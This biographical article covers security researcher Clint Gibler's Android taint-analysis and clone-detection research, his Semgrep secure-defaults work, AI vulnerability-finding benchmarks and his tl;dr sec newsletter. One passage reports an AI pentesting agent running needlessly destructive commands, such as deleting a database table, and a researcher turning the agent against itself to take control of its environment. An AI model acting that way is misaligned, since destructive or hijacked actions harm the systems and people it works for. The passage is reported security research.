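# Clint Gibler: security researcher and founder of the tl;dr sec newsletter

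## Who is Clint Gibler, and what did he research at UC Davis?

Clint Gibler is an American computer security researcher who writes tl;dr sec, a weekly newsletter on new security research. He did his bachelor's degree in computer science at Case Western Reserve University from 2005 to 2009 and his doctorate at the University of California, Davis, from 2009 to 2014, according to The Org's career profile, *Clint Gibler*. He went on to the security consultancy NCC Group, where he was a research director by 2018, according to *Clint Gibler* (2018), a speaker biography from the software security non-profit OWASP. He then moved to r2c, the maker of the code scanner Semgrep, which later renamed itself Semgrep. He was its head of security research when he spoke at BSidesSF (2025), a San Francisco security conference. In June 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead its cybersecurity work with Michael Aiello,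 and he continued writing the newsletter.

At UC Davis he belonged to the group of computer scientist Hao Chen, whose CV lists Gibler, Jonathan Crussell and Ryan Stevens among his doctoral students. The group's papers on Android apps in 2012 and 2013 included two with Gibler as first author and two with Crussell. Android suited this kind of research because most of its app markets let developers publish without review, and anyone could download hundreds of thousands of free apps and take them apart.

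### Tracing data through a program

Suppose an app contains these three lines:

```
place   = phone.getLocation()
request = "show an ad near " + place
adServer.send(request)
```

Static analysis means examining a program's code for flaws without running it. Taint analysis is a form of static analysis that traces data from a source, where it enters the program, to a sink, where it could leave or do harm. Here the source is the call that reads the phone's location. The analysis marks `place` as tainted, then marks `request` too, because it contains `place`. It then finds tainted data going into a network call on the third line and reports a leak.

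The report can be a false positive, meaning that the flaw it describes doesn't exist. For example, an app might store the location in an object that also holds the screen size, then pass that object to advertising code that reads only the size. A cautious analysis treats the whole object as tainted, so it still reports a leak.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. The three lines above do not contain one, because nobody has broken in and the code does what its author wrote it to do. The same tracing finds vulnerabilities when the source is text a stranger types into a web form and the sink is, for example, a database command. Gibler's first paper as lead author was about tracing data outward, off the phone.

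### AndroidLeaks

In the 2012 paper *AndroidLeaks*, Gibler, Crussell, Jeremy Erickson and Hao Chen applied taint analysis to 24,350 Android apps. At that time, Android showed users a list of the permissions an app requested when they installed it, and they had to accept all of them or do without the app. A maps app needs the phone's location and internet access to work. If it also carries advertising, the same two permissions let it send the location to advertisers, and the permission list looks the same either way.

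A tool that looks for private data needs a list of the program calls that return it. Android's documentation gave only part of that list, so the team worked out the rest from Android's source code. Certain helper functions inside Android stop a call unless the app holds a named permission. The team's program went through every method in the Android framework and traced the chain of calls each one sets off. When it reached a helper, it recorded the named permission for every method along the path. If method A calls method B, and B checks for the location permission, then A needs that permission too. With some additions by hand, this produced a map of more than 2,000 methods and the permissions they require. The internet permission needed the most manual work, because Android enforces it outside the Java code that the program could read.

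The map supplied the sources and sinks. Every call that requires permission for location, phone state, network state or audio recording became a source, and every call that requires internet access became a sink. Text messages and Bluetooth can also carry data off a phone. In an August draft of *AndroidLeaks*, Gibler, Crussell and colleagues (2011) had identified the relevant calls but left them for later work. According to the draft, the tool also doesn't account for changes to the data before it is sent, so a device number that an app scrambles first still counts as a leak.

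For each app, AndroidLeaks converts the code back into ordinary Java form and uses WALA, a program analysis library from IBM, to find which methods call which. The tool drops any app that lacks a source or a sink, because such an app cannot leak. For the rest, WALA builds a graph of how statements depend on one another, and AndroidLeaks follows it forward from the value each source returns. If that value reaches an argument of a sink, the tool reports a potential leak.

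WALA alone would have missed many flows of private data. An app can request its location from Android once, or it can register as a listener, and Android then calls one of the app's methods whenever the phone moves. The location arrives as an argument to that method rather than as the return value of a source call, so AndroidLeaks looks for these registrations and taints the method's arguments. It also taints any object whose constructor receives tainted data, any collection to which a tainted item is added, and any object that contains tainted data. After each of these steps, it traces the data forward again until it reaches a sink or has nothing left to follow.

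Each report lists the class and method that contain the leak, along with its source and sink. Developers add advertising to an app by bundling an ad company's library, so the class shows whether the leak is in the library or in the developer's own code. This mattered to developers as much as to users, because the libraries came precompiled and ran with all of the app's permissions, and developers had no easy way to see what the libraries sent.

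The run took 30 hours on one server. It flagged 57,299 potential leaks in 7,414 apps, and 64% of the leaks were in advertising code. About 93% of all the leaks involved numbers that identify the phone, such as its device ID. Another 3,405 leaks in 969 apps involved location, and 347 in 115 apps involved recorded audio. All the audio leaks were in the apps' own code. Several of those the team checked came from apps for viewing internet cameras, which presumably are meant to send sound. Gibler and his colleagues counted any transfer of personal data off the phone as a leak and did not try to judge intent.

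The paper's summary gives 2,342 apps as manually verified, but the team extrapolated that figure from 60 leaks it checked by hand, most of them in advertising libraries. The team confirmed 39 of the 60, a false positive rate of 35%. Those 39 leaks recur 5,007 times across the 2,342 apps because many apps carry the same version of the same library. The extrapolation is sensible for code that behaves identically in every app, but less reliable for libraries that first check whether their host app has permission to read the location, which the paper mentions as a cause of errors.

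Most of the false positives came from apps with more than one advertising library. In an earlier draft of *AndroidLeaks*, Gibler, Crussell and colleagues traced them to the rule that taints whole objects. In Android one object manages everything on a screen, so once it is tainted, every advertising library attached to that screen appears to receive private data. The same draft reported 9,631 leaks in 3,258 apps, fewer than the later version found in a collection of nearly the same size. Part of the gap comes from 4,142 apps that the earlier version could not process, but such a large change between drafts reflects the tool at least as much as the apps. Gibler later became a critic of academic static analysis.

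AndroidLeaks also missed real leaks. It did not track data sent between an app's components through Android's messaging system, or data passed between apps. It ignored native code, which 7% of the apps contained, and an app's own private data, such as saved files. The main alternative at the time was TaintDroid, a modified version of Android that tracked private data while an app ran. TaintDroid observed leaks directly, so it raised fewer false alarms, but a person had to operate each app and would see only the behaviour they triggered. Gibler and colleagues proposed using AndroidLeaks to narrow down the set of apps and TaintDroid to test those that remained.

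Android's permission system has changed since this research. Starting with version 6, released in 2015, apps ask for sensitive permissions while they run, and a user can refuse one and keep the app. The permission prompt still does not show the user where the data goes afterwards.

### Copied apps

Advertising also gave people a reason to copy apps. Free tools turn Android code back into an editable form, so a plagiarist can take a free app, put in their own advertising account and upload the result to another market. In their 2012 paper *Attack of the Clones*, Crussell, Gibler and Chen presented DNADroid, a tool for finding such copies. They defined a clone as an app with similar code but a different owner, and identified owners by the cryptographic key that signs each app.

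A plagiarist can rename everything in a program and shuffle its statements, so comparing text is not much use. DNADroid compares dependence graphs. Each statement in a method is a point in the graph, and a line joins two statements when one uses a value that the other computes. Renaming leaves the graph alone, and so does reordering statements that do not depend on each other. For every method *f* in app A, the tool looks for the best match in app B and computes

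sim_A(B) = Σ|m(f)| / Σ|f|

where |f| is the number of statements in the method's graph and |m(f)| the number in its match. The result is the share of A that also appears in B. The team called two apps clones if the score was at least 70% in either direction. Taking the higher score closes an obvious loophole: a plagiarist can pad the copy with new code and so lower the copy's score, but has no way to change the original.

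From 75,000 free apps, the team picked 9,400 pairs with similar names and descriptions. DNADroid found 191 pairs of clones, which implied at least 141 plagiarised apps, and the team confirmed every pair by comparing screens and behaviour by hand. In 65% of the 141 cases, the copy used different libraries from the original, and the differences always included the advertising libraries. A copy of one download manager on a Chinese app market kept 99.9% of the original code but used a different ad company's library.

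Comparing graphs is slow, and the cluster of four machines processed 0.71 pairs of apps a minute. At that speed, checking every pair among 75,000 apps would have taken more than 7,000 years. The system therefore compared only apps preselected by name and description, so a plagiarist could escape detection by describing the copy in another language.

A year later, Crussell, Gibler and Chen eliminated pairwise comparison in *AnDarwin*. The tool splits each method's graph into connected pieces and counts how many statements of each of 20 types a piece contains. Locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar items in the same bucket, then groups similar pieces from all the apps at once. Each group is a "feature", and each app is represented as a set of features. AnDarwin discards any feature that occurs in more than 250 apps, since code that common almost certainly comes from a shared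 library. It measures the similarity of two apps by dividing the number of features they share by the total number of distinct features found in either app, and it uses a second hashing technique to estimate this without comparing every pair.

AnDarwin found at least 4,295 apps that had been copied among 265,359 apps from 17 markets. Extracting the graphs took four and a half days, and the comparison then took under ten hours. Crussell and colleagues used DNADroid to check a sample of the clusters and put the false positive rate at 3.72%. They could not measure how many copies the tool missed, because no complete list of copies existed. The clusters also helped them find malware, because apps that requested far more permissions than nearly identical apps were often malicious. Of the malicious apps found this way, 169 were new to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus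 programs.

### AdRob and the cost of plagiarism

A copy does little harm if nobody installs it, so in *AdRob* (2013) Gibler and his colleagues set out to measure how much the copies were used and how much the original developers lost as a result. Gibler led the work with Stevens, Crussell and Chen at Davis and Hui Zang and Heesook Choi at Sprint Research, part of the American phone company.

The team started from the same collection of 265,359 apps, in which a tool like AnDarwin had grouped 44,268 apps into 5,431 clusters of near-copies. They also recorded advertising traffic on a large US mobile network for 12 days in the summer of 2012, capturing about 19 million impressions (ads displayed to users). They matched the apps to the traffic using the client ID, a code that an ad company gives a developer so that it knows whom to pay. An app stores its client ID in its files and sends it with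 every ad request. By extracting the IDs from the apps and looking for them in the traffic, the team could see how many ads each app had shown and to roughly how many people.

Developers often publish the same app under several accounts, which is not plagiarism, so the team merged accounts that appeared to have the same owner. They did this in three steps, and the results depended heavily on the third.

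| Evidence used to merge owners | Clusters with more than one owner | Impressions lost to copies | Users lost to copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer account | 610 | 52% | 49% |
| Also the signing certificate | 370 | 51% | 48% |
| Also the client ID | 128 | 14% | 10% |

In nearly a quarter of the clusters, the loss at the first step was exactly 50%. These clusters were pairs of apps under different accounts that shared a client ID, so the same traffic counted once for each app. After the third step, such pairs had a single owner and were excluded. The drop also casts some doubt on AnDarwin's count of victims, which relied only on accounts and signing keys and may include developers who copied their own apps.

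Gibler and colleagues also had difficulty telling the original app from its copies. Upload dates and download counts are unreliable, since plagiarists have published stolen test versions before the real app came out. The researchers treated the owner with the most impressions in each cluster as the original developer. When this assumption is wrong, the method understates the loss, so they describe the losses of 14% of advertising revenue and 10% of users as lower bounds.

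If the true original was missing from the collection, the method would treat a popular copy as the original and could overstate the loss. The percentages are also based on the assumption that everyone who used a copy would otherwise have used the original. They measure ads shown because the traffic did not show what each ad was worth. The final figures are based on roughly 400,000 impressions, about 2% of those recorded. All of these impressions came from one American network, while some of the markets with the highest proportion of apps in clone clusters were Chinese. The figures are best read as an estimate for a small set of American users in 2012.

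The paper recommended mostly economic measures. Gibler and his colleagues doubted that any detector would catch every copied app, and suggested that markets charge developers a registration fee and that ad companies either do the same or withhold a new developer's earnings until someone has vetted the apps. Such a fee costs far more for someone who opens dozens of accounts than for an honest developer who pays it once. They were somewhat cautious about the proposal because cheap and open entry had also drawn honest developers to Android.

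## What did he do at NCC Group and Semgrep?

Gibler joined NCC Group in July 2014, straight after his doctorate. Companies hire the consultancy for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find flaws. He began as a software security engineer in the group's internet domain business and became a consultant in January 2016, according to a copy of his CV on the site Stackforce. He tested web applications, mobile apps and networks for clients ranging from small start-ups to companies with tens of thousands of employees.

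Gibler's CV lists him as research director at NCC Group from September 2017 and also as technical director from December 2018. A 2019 ShellCon biography confirms the first title, and he gave both in a Snyk podcast interview, *Sustainable And Scalable Ways To Buy Down Risk With Clint Gibler*. As research director he oversaw research at NCC's San Francisco Bay Area offices, which had more than 30 consultants, according to the CV. He helped the consultants choose and plan projects, allocated money and paid research time, and reviewed their talks, papers and tools before release.

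He also advised clients on automating their security work, and some wanted help with a scanner they had already bought. He told Snyk that such companies should first sort their vulnerabilities from the past year or two by class, then choose a technique for each class, because even a well-tuned scanner may be the wrong tool for some classes.

Two of his talks from these years led towards his next job. In the workshop *Augmenting Penetration Testing with Lightweight Static Analysis* (2019), he and Daniel DeFreez, a friend from UC Davis, set out to teach testers to build small analysis tools. Examples included a search for passwords and keys that looks only at the quoted text in a program, and a check for endpoints, the addresses at which an application accepts requests, that never call the function that checks permissions. The second talk, *How to 10X Your Company's Security* (2020), condensed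 many other people's talks and blog posts, the same kind of reading that went into the newsletter he had started in 2019. In *New Job, Burp Multiplayer, Chaos Engineering Book*, an October 2020 issue of tl;dr sec, he wrote that he had noticed during this work that many application security teams were putting less effort into finding vulnerabilities and more into secure defaults.

### The case for secure defaults

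During his doctorate, Gibler had interned at Fortify, which sold static analysis software, and he expected NCC's testers to use similarly advanced tools. Instead, they mostly used a program for intercepting web traffic, a text editor and grep, a command that prints every line containing given text. He describes this in *The future of AppSec and why I joined r2c* (2020), an essay on his new employer's blog.

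The testers were short of time, and a commercial scanner could run for hours and return hundreds of false positives. Many scanners needed code that would compile, which clients rarely supplied. Vendors often charged by lines of code or number of developers, which didn't suit a firm that moved from client to client. Learning to write custom checks could take hours or days, and writing each one could take hours more. TrustFoundry, another testing firm, also says that getting a client's project to build can take several days, so testers often search the code with grep.

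Companies with bigger budgets weren't much happier. One start-up told Gibler that it had paid about $150,000 for a scanner that produced a single medium-severity finding in a year. At a 2018 panel, the security executive Zane Lackey asked a few hundred people who was happy with their scanner, and nobody raised a hand. Both are anecdotes that Gibler told on the blog of a company building a competing product.

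His main argument holds even if scanners are good. He wrote that no tool will find every vulnerability, and that finding one does not stop developers from writing the next. He wanted security teams to build libraries that are safe to use without special care, then run a lightweight check that developers use them. He still saw a place for finding vulnerabilities, but thought it was a worse use of a security team's time.

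SQL injection is the standard example. An application pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the visitor types something that the database runs as part of the command. To find these flaws, a reviewer has to trace every path from visitor to database. In *Stop grepping code* (2020), r2c cited Google's alternative, a data type called TrustedSqlString. The database library accepts only commands of this type, which can be made only from text the developers control. Visitors can still supply values, such as a name to look up, but can't change the command.

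Web frameworks did something similar for cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a script to run in another visitor's browser. Frameworks such as Django and Ruby on Rails convert special characters in user text so that the browser displays the text instead of running it. Gibler credits these frameworks, rather than scanners, with most of the improvement in web security, but his essay has no figures to support this.

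Hardaway (2021), a colleague of Gibler's at r2c, cited a Microsoft analysis in *Scale Your Security by Embracing Secure Defaults and Eliminating Bug Classes*. It covered 63 memory flaws that affected older versions of Windows but not Windows Vista. Microsoft removed 26 of them by banning risky functions such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. It removed another 27 through annotations, which tell a static analysis tool how large each block of memory should be. Looking for flaws therefore contributed about as much as banning functions did. The sample leaves out every flaw that survived into Vista, so it can't show how much of the vulnerability class disappeared.

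### How Semgrep works

Semgrep is the light check in this scheme. Take Python's `os.system`, which passes a piece of text to the operating system to run as a command. A company that wants its developers to use something safer could ban it with this rule:

```
rules:
  - id: no-os-system
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    pattern: os.system(...)
    message: Use our run_command library instead.
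```

The three dots stand for any arguments. Semgrep parses both the pattern and the code into syntax trees, which represent the structure of a program rather than its characters, and looks for places where the trees match. Suppose it scans these four lines:

```
from os import system as run
run("ping " + host)
# os.system() is banned, see the wiki
os.system("clear")
```

| Line | Text search for `os.system(` | Semgrep rule |
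|---|---|---|
| `run("ping " + host)` | Misses it | Reports it |
| `# os.system() is banned, see the wiki` | Reports it | Ignores it |
| `os.system("clear")` | Reports it | Reports it |

The `ping` line is the dangerous one because, if a visitor supplies `host`, they can add a second command after the address and the machine will run that too. The text search misses this line because the developer imported the function under another name, but it does report a comment, which never runs. Trail of Bits' *30 new Semgrep rules* (2024) warns that Semgrep's plain text mode can also report commented-out code, which the Python mode skips.

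The last line only clears the screen, and nobody can exploit it. The report is therefore a false positive for someone looking for vulnerabilities, but correct for someone enforcing a ban. Secure defaults need so little analysis because the tool only has to check whether a function appears, not where its input came from.

The same approach covers the exceptions that frameworks allow. For example, Rails has a `raw` function that turns off its XSS protection. GitHub's *How to leverage security frameworks and libraries for secure code* (2021) points out that reviewing the few places that use it is much easier than reviewing every place where an application displays user data. Developers will tolerate such checks only if they are quick and accurate. Hardaway recommended keeping scans under five minutes and dropping any check whose reports are right less than 95% of the time.

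### Flaws that depend on what an application should allow

The `os.system` rule finds nothing wrong with this code:

```
def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    return database.get_invoice(invoice_id)
```

A customer who opens invoice 1041 can change the number in the web address to 1042 and read someone else's invoice. Security researchers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The code contains no dangerous function, and the same two lines would be fine for serving public price lists. They are a flaw only because the company wants invoices to be private, and nothing in the code indicates that.

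Rules can still help a little. The permission check from Gibler's workshop would flag this endpoint because it never calls an authorisation function. Semgrep's page on PyPI, the Python package index, has a similar rule for a trading application, which reports any method that makes a transaction without verifying it first. Such rules work only after someone has turned the company's intention into a function call. They also don't check whether the call is the right one, so an endpoint could pass if it checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the invoice is theirs.

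Secure defaults therefore suit vulnerability classes in which the unsafe code looks much the same everywhere and has a safe replacement. SQL injection and XSS are the clearest cases. In an issue of tl;dr sec, Gibler praised a talk about similar work at DocuSign on four other classes, including unsafe XML parsing and open redirects, where a link on a trusted site forwards the visitor to an attacker's site. Hardaway left complex business logic to penetration tests and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. That leaves out a lot, since slides from a talk hosted by OWASP's Los Angeles chapter (OWASP LA, 2026) rank IDOR and a closely related flaw as the top security risk for APIs, the interfaces that programs use to communicate.

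### His role at Semgrep

Before he joined r2c, Gibler had started writing a lightweight static analysis tool and found it too much work to maintain. DeFreez told him about the company. Gibler then described his ideal job to r2c's chief executive, Isaac Evans, and the company hired him to do it, starting in April 2020.

Gibler did not found Semgrep, although Stackforce heads his CV "Co-Founder". Evans, Drew Dennison and Luke O'Malley founded the company in 2017, according to Semgrep's company history. The scanner also predates his time there. Yoann Padioleau wrote the first version at Facebook and joined r2c in 2019. Gibler did co-found a small firm called Practical Program Analysis with DeFreez.

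As head of security research, he led the research team, advised on the product and worked with the marketing staff to publish the team's findings. Before he took the job, he told Dennison at a conference that people should be able to write Semgrep rules in a browser without installing anything, and two days later Dennison sent him a working version.

Much of his public work promoted secure defaults. He gave talks such as *Embrace Secure Defaults, Block Anti-patterns, and Kill Bug Classes with Semgrep*, and in 2024 he and Rami McCarthy published awesome-secure-defaults, a list of free libraries that developers can search by programming language or vulnerability class. Its topics include cryptography, XML and unpacking zip files, as he explained in *Negotiation Tips & Interview Questions, Paved Road, awesome-secure-defaults*. De Cremer and Merloni (2023), also researchers at the company, made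 the same case in *Secure defaults*, comparing fixing flaws one by one to mopping the floor with the tap still running.

Semgrep went beyond secure defaults, presumably because customers had plenty of old code that those defaults didn't protect. In *Stop grepping code*, r2c had described tracing data across a whole program as resource-intensive, slow and imprecise. Gibler nevertheless listed taint analysis among the company's plans in his essay a few months later, and by 2023 Semgrep had an engine that traced data from file to file.

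### Testing AI agents

In September 2025 Romain Gaucher, Vasilii Ermilov and Gibler published *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, a test of how well AI agents find vulnerabilities. Gibler, listed third, led the team behind it, but the post does not list each author's contribution.

They chose 11 open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, asking each agent to look for one vulnerability class at a time. The team then checked all 445 reports by hand and tested most of them on a running application.

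| Vulnerability class | Claude Code: real / reported | Codex: real / reported |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 6 / 58 | 5 / 37 |
| IDOR | 13 / 59 | 0 / 5 |
| Path traversal (reading files outside the permitted folder) | 5 / 36 | 8 / 17 |
| SQL injection | 2 / 38 | 0 / 5 |
| Server-side request forgery (making a server send requests for an attacker) | 8 / 65 | 8 / 23 |
| XSS | 12 / 74 | 0 / 28 |
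| All | 46 / 330 (14%) | 21 / 115 (18%) |

Gaucher and colleagues concluded that the agents were good at understanding context, which finding IDOR requires, but poor at following data through a program, which finding SQL injection and XSS requires. That would make AI useful where secure defaults are weakest. But the evidence that the agents understand context well is thin. Ten of Claude Code's 13 real IDOR findings came from one application, where all its IDOR reports were correct. In the other ten applications, only 3 of its 49 IDOR reports were correct.

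The prompt may also have raised the number of false positives, because it stated that someone had already reported several vulnerabilities of the given class, whether or not any existed. The team could not estimate how many vulnerabilities the agents missed, because nobody had a complete list of the vulnerabilities in these applications.

Results also changed from run to run. The team repeated the IDOR search three times on three of the applications, and in one application Claude Code reported 3, then 6, then 11 flaws. This is a problem because many tracking systems assume that a flaw missing from the latest scan has been fixed. The main experiment with Claude Code cost $114.

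Gibler left Semgrep for OpenAI in June 2026. He wrote in *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security* that he had been happy at Semgrep and wasn't looking for a job, but he thought AI was making it practical to eliminate vulnerability classes. On 12 June, Semgrep published *3.5x more true positives* (2026), a benchmark of newer models that quotes him under his OpenAI title.

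This time the company used applications whose vulnerabilities its researchers had already catalogued, so it could measure misses as well as false alarms. With a detailed prompt, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was right in 71% of its reports but found only 13% of the known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right in 69% and found 9%. The models were accurate on the endpoints they examined but overlooked most of the others. Semgrep's own product uses static analysis to list the endpoints and passes them to the model one at a time. With Opus 4.8, it found 44% of the vulnerabilities at about the same accuracy, and each real one cost $0.62 to find, compared with $0.77 using the prompt alone. The product still missed more than half of the vulnerabilities, even though Semgrep was testing it against the company's own list.

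## How did tl;dr sec begin, and how does it work?

The "sec" in the newsletter's name is short for security, and "tl;dr" is an internet abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" that people often write above a summary. Gibler's CV dates the newsletter to February 2019, but the first issue, *Hello World* (2019), went out on 19 May, so he may have begun planning it in February.

Gibler started tl;dr sec with his friend and colleague DeFreez. They sent the first issue to friends and to people who had left an email address at Gibler's BSidesSF talk that year. They promised articles on application security and automated bug finding, summaries of talks and papers, and useful links. The main item was a long summary of a 2018 talk about how PayPal scans every code change for bugs specific to PayPal. Gibler asked readers whether the tone and length were right.

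Gibler was already following other people's research closely at NCC Group. In October 2020 he wrote in tl;dr sec that he had spent thousands of hours on it in his last years there. In *On Accepting Sponsors*, an undated statement from the newsletter's early years, he called condensing research for other people one of his favourite things to do, and said that a job made up mostly of doing research and sharing other people's would be close to his dream role.

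DeFreez's role later ended or shrank, since tl;dr sec's *Authors* (2025) lists Gibler as the only writer. tl;dr sec's *Newsletter* archive dates issue 354 to 12 November 2026, so the newsletter has averaged about nine issues every ten weeks since it began.

### One issue from top to bottom

Issue 321 of tl;dr sec, *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*, came out in late March 2026 and has all the usual parts. It opens with a personal note, here about a week of security conferences in San Francisco. Next come an advertisement and 20 items in six sections, with a second advertisement after the first section.

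| Section | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AppSec | 2 | A change meant to strengthen a news reader's login let people in without a valid password |
| Cloud security | 6 | An archive of the changes Amazon makes to its standard access policies |
| Supply chain (outside code that software depends on) | 4 | Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner |
| Blue team (defending systems) | 2 | A Russian espionage group left its own server open |
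| Red team (attacking systems to test them) | 3 | A tool that finds Windows programs an attacker could trick into loading malicious code |
| AI + Security | 3 | A personal AI assistant that never sees its owner's passwords |

Most items have a headline that links to the original and a paragraph or two that name the authors and their employer and explain what they did. Items that Gibler groups as "quicklinks" get a line at most. He usually puts his own opinions in a separate paragraph after a light bulb symbol, which three of the 20 items have. He leaves some opinions unmarked, such as the laughing face after the news that Amazon had rewarded a researcher with a $100 gift card for its own merchandise shop.

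The issue ends with ten miscellaneous links, including one to a magician's quick outfit changes and one on how farmers bred a single wild plant into broccoli and Brussels sprouts. Gibler then invites readers to reply and to forward the email.

The format has changed only gradually. The October 2020 issue had one advertisement and a contents list near the top, which he later dropped. tl;dr sec's *Share blog updates* (2022), a blank template apparently published on the website by mistake, already contains the greeting, sponsor slot and farewell, with "TODO" in place of the week's material.

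### What a summary keeps and what a remark adds

One of the cloud items in issue 321 is about AWS Security Agent, an AI agent from Amazon's cloud division that carries out penetration tests. Three of its developers and their colleagues had published a post on how it works and how they tested it on CVE Bench, a set of known vulnerabilities for AI agents to exploit. Gibler's summary leaves out the design almost entirely and keeps the three scores, along with the conditions behind each:

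- 92.5% when the agent received instructions of the kind used in hacking contests and a grader checked its progress after every step
- 80% without either kind of help, which is closer to a real test
- 65% with a language model whose training data ended before the benchmark's first release

The first number alone gives a flattering picture of the product. Gibler praised the post for its detail and asked about the drop to 65%. The answers might have been in the newer model's training data, or the older model might simply be worse. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because the models differ in both training data and ability. This matters to buyers because a model that had memorised the benchmark would do less well on software that wasn't in its training data.

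In the next item, Gibler summarised the work of Richard Fan, who had found five vulnerabilities in the same product. Fan got the agent to attack itself, which gave him full control of the environment it ran in. He also found that it sometimes used needlessly destructive commands, such as one that deletes a database table. A reader who follows only Amazon's blog would probably have missed Fan's findings.

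In July 2026, Gibler was unusually blunt about a benchmark from Snyk, a security company that sells a code scanner. Snyk had compared language models with its own scanner on ten small applications, using the scanner's findings as the reference. In the tl;dr sec issue *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion, PHP Ecosystem Security, New MCP Spec*, Gibler wrote that the benchmark "felt like a puff piece", because a product will naturally do well on small applications it has already been tested on. He suggested using large, real applications instead and publishing the code. Of the 19 remarks marked with a light bulb in issues 321, 335, 341 and 344, this is the only one that dismisses the work it discusses.

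### Subscribers

The site advertised more than 90,000 subscribers in 2025 and still gave the same figure in November 2026. The list has grown a great deal since Gibler's first email to friends and conference-goers, but its recent growth is unclear. It may have levelled off, or the site's figure may be out of date.

For comparison, TLDR InfoSec, a separate publication with a similar name and a team of editors, has 410,000 subscribers, according to TLDR's page for advertisers, *Reach cybersecurity teams where they actually pay attention*. The training organisation SANS reports 387,000 for its news digest, NewsBites. Vulnerable U (2026), a weekly newsletter by Gibler's friend Matt Johansen, claims more than 32,000. All these figures, including Gibler's, are the publishers' own.

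The number of subscribers also differs from the number of readers. TLDR reports that 42% of recipients open its security newsletter, which would be about 172,000 people. Gibler's public figure counts only subscribers, although under his terms sponsors can get the number of people who opened their issue. The public figure also leaves out people who read the free website archive without subscribing.

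An older tl;dr sec sponsorship page describes the subscribers as a mix of working engineers and analysts, security managers, heads of security, company founders and "a VC or two". In a testimonial on the tl;dr sec site, an executive who had found it almost impossible to keep up with good tools and talks calls the newsletter "absolute gold". The publisher picked that quotation, so it is weak evidence of what practitioners in general think, but it describes a plausible use for the newsletter as a filter for people who no longer have time to follow technical research themselves.

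### Who pays for it

The newsletter is free, and sponsors pay for it. In his statement on sponsorship, Gibler wrote that he had worried about taking advertisements. But he had bills for the domain name, the mailing service and the accounting for the small company behind the newsletter. He also wanted to learn how to run a business and find out whether this kind of work could one day support him.

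He considered two alternatives to sponsorship. Industry analysts charge companies thousands of dollars a year or more for reports, but he had heard that some of these firms could feel "pay to play". Individual writers charge readers perhaps $100 to $300 a year. He liked that model but doubted that enough security professionals would pay, and admitted that he was often unwilling to pay for such writing himself. He settled on sponsors as an experiment he could stop at any time, since he didn't need the money.

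Under his early terms, advertisements would go in a clearly marked section, and sponsors would have no say over the rest of the issue, which might cover a competitor's new tool or criticism of the sponsor. He would not officially endorse any product or give sponsors readers' names or addresses.

The 2026 issues separate advertising from the rest of the newsletter less strictly. Some sponsored links now appear inside the ordinary lists, marked with an asterisk and a note underneath. Gibler also adds a friendly comment after the larger advertisements. In August 2026 the testing software company PortSwigger bought the first slot in tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Incident Black Hat Talk, CSS Bomb in your Inbox* (2026), and beneath it he called PortSwigger's research team one of the best in web security. The terms ruled out official endorsement, but readers could easily mistake his comment for an endorsement.

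The first item after that advertisement was a summary of PortSwigger research. In September, tl;dr sec's *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs* also followed an advertisement from Datadog, a monitoring company, with a summary of Datadog research. Neither case shows that a sponsor bought coverage. The PortSwigger research came from a talk at Black Hat, a major security conference, and Gibler had featured Datadog's research in July, in an issue that Datadog did not sponsor. But readers have to trust that he keeps sponsorship separate from coverage, and placing a sponsor's research right after its advertisement makes that harder.

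Gibler no longer sells the slots alone. He wrote in the August issue that Bryan Solari, a friend from NCC Group, handles sales for tl;dr sec and most other security newsletters and podcasts of this kind. How Gibler covers his own employers became a more pressing question as he wrote more about AI.

### Longer summaries and events

Gibler began with long summaries and kept writing them alongside the weekly email for several years. The archive page, tl;dr sec's *Summary*, includes one on how the design company Figma moved its staff to phishing-resistant logins. In October 2023, he and Francis Odum published a survey of more than 20 companies that sell supply chain security. In August 2024, he covered more than 60 AI talks from that summer's three Las Vegas conferences in a piece he said people could read in 15 minutes. That is the newest entry on the page, so he now seems to publish mostly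 through the weekly issue.

He also records interviews, sometimes with sponsors. When Harmonic Security advertised in issue 300, he added a link to his interview with its chief executive.

tl;dr sec held its first community event at Semgrep's San Francisco office on 20 March 2026, the evening before BSidesSF. Guests had to register, and the hosts approved each one, according to the invitation. Gibler interviewed Scott Behrens of Netflix and Travis McPeak, a security engineer who had contributed to the site in 2021. Five days later he helped run a morning of short talks with newsletter writer Daniel Miessler and the investment firm Decibel, as he had announced in tl;dr sec's *AI is Eating Security, BSidesSF & RSA, Claude Finds Firefox 0-days*.

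### The limits of one person's selection

Gibler generally leaves out the latest breaches, newly announced vulnerabilities and industry quarrels, because he wants to give readers things they can use at work. Someone responsible for responding to incidents would need both tl;dr sec and a weekly news digest such as *this week in security*. In mid-November 2026, the headlines in that digest's *Past issues* included a Microsoft cloud outage and a hack of the company Fireworks AI that reached Cursor, Uber and Notion. Gibler's headlines three days earlier were about hacking by AI agents, the delay between a patch's release and defenders' response, and security fixes that never reach older versions of software.

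He has also written that complete impartiality is impossible, because the people he talks to and the sites he follows affect what he sees. Many of those people are friends. About a week before Behrens spoke at the community event, Gibler praised a talk by "my Netflix friends" Behrens and Justice Cassel, a disclosure that helps readers judge the praise. He gave good reasons for it. The two had measured the accuracy and cost of several ways to find vulnerabilities with AI and had released their code.

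Omissions are harder to judge because readers can't tell whether Gibler rejected a missing paper, ran out of room or never saw it. His stated policy is to be kind and to promote good work, so he presumably skips most of what he considers poor.

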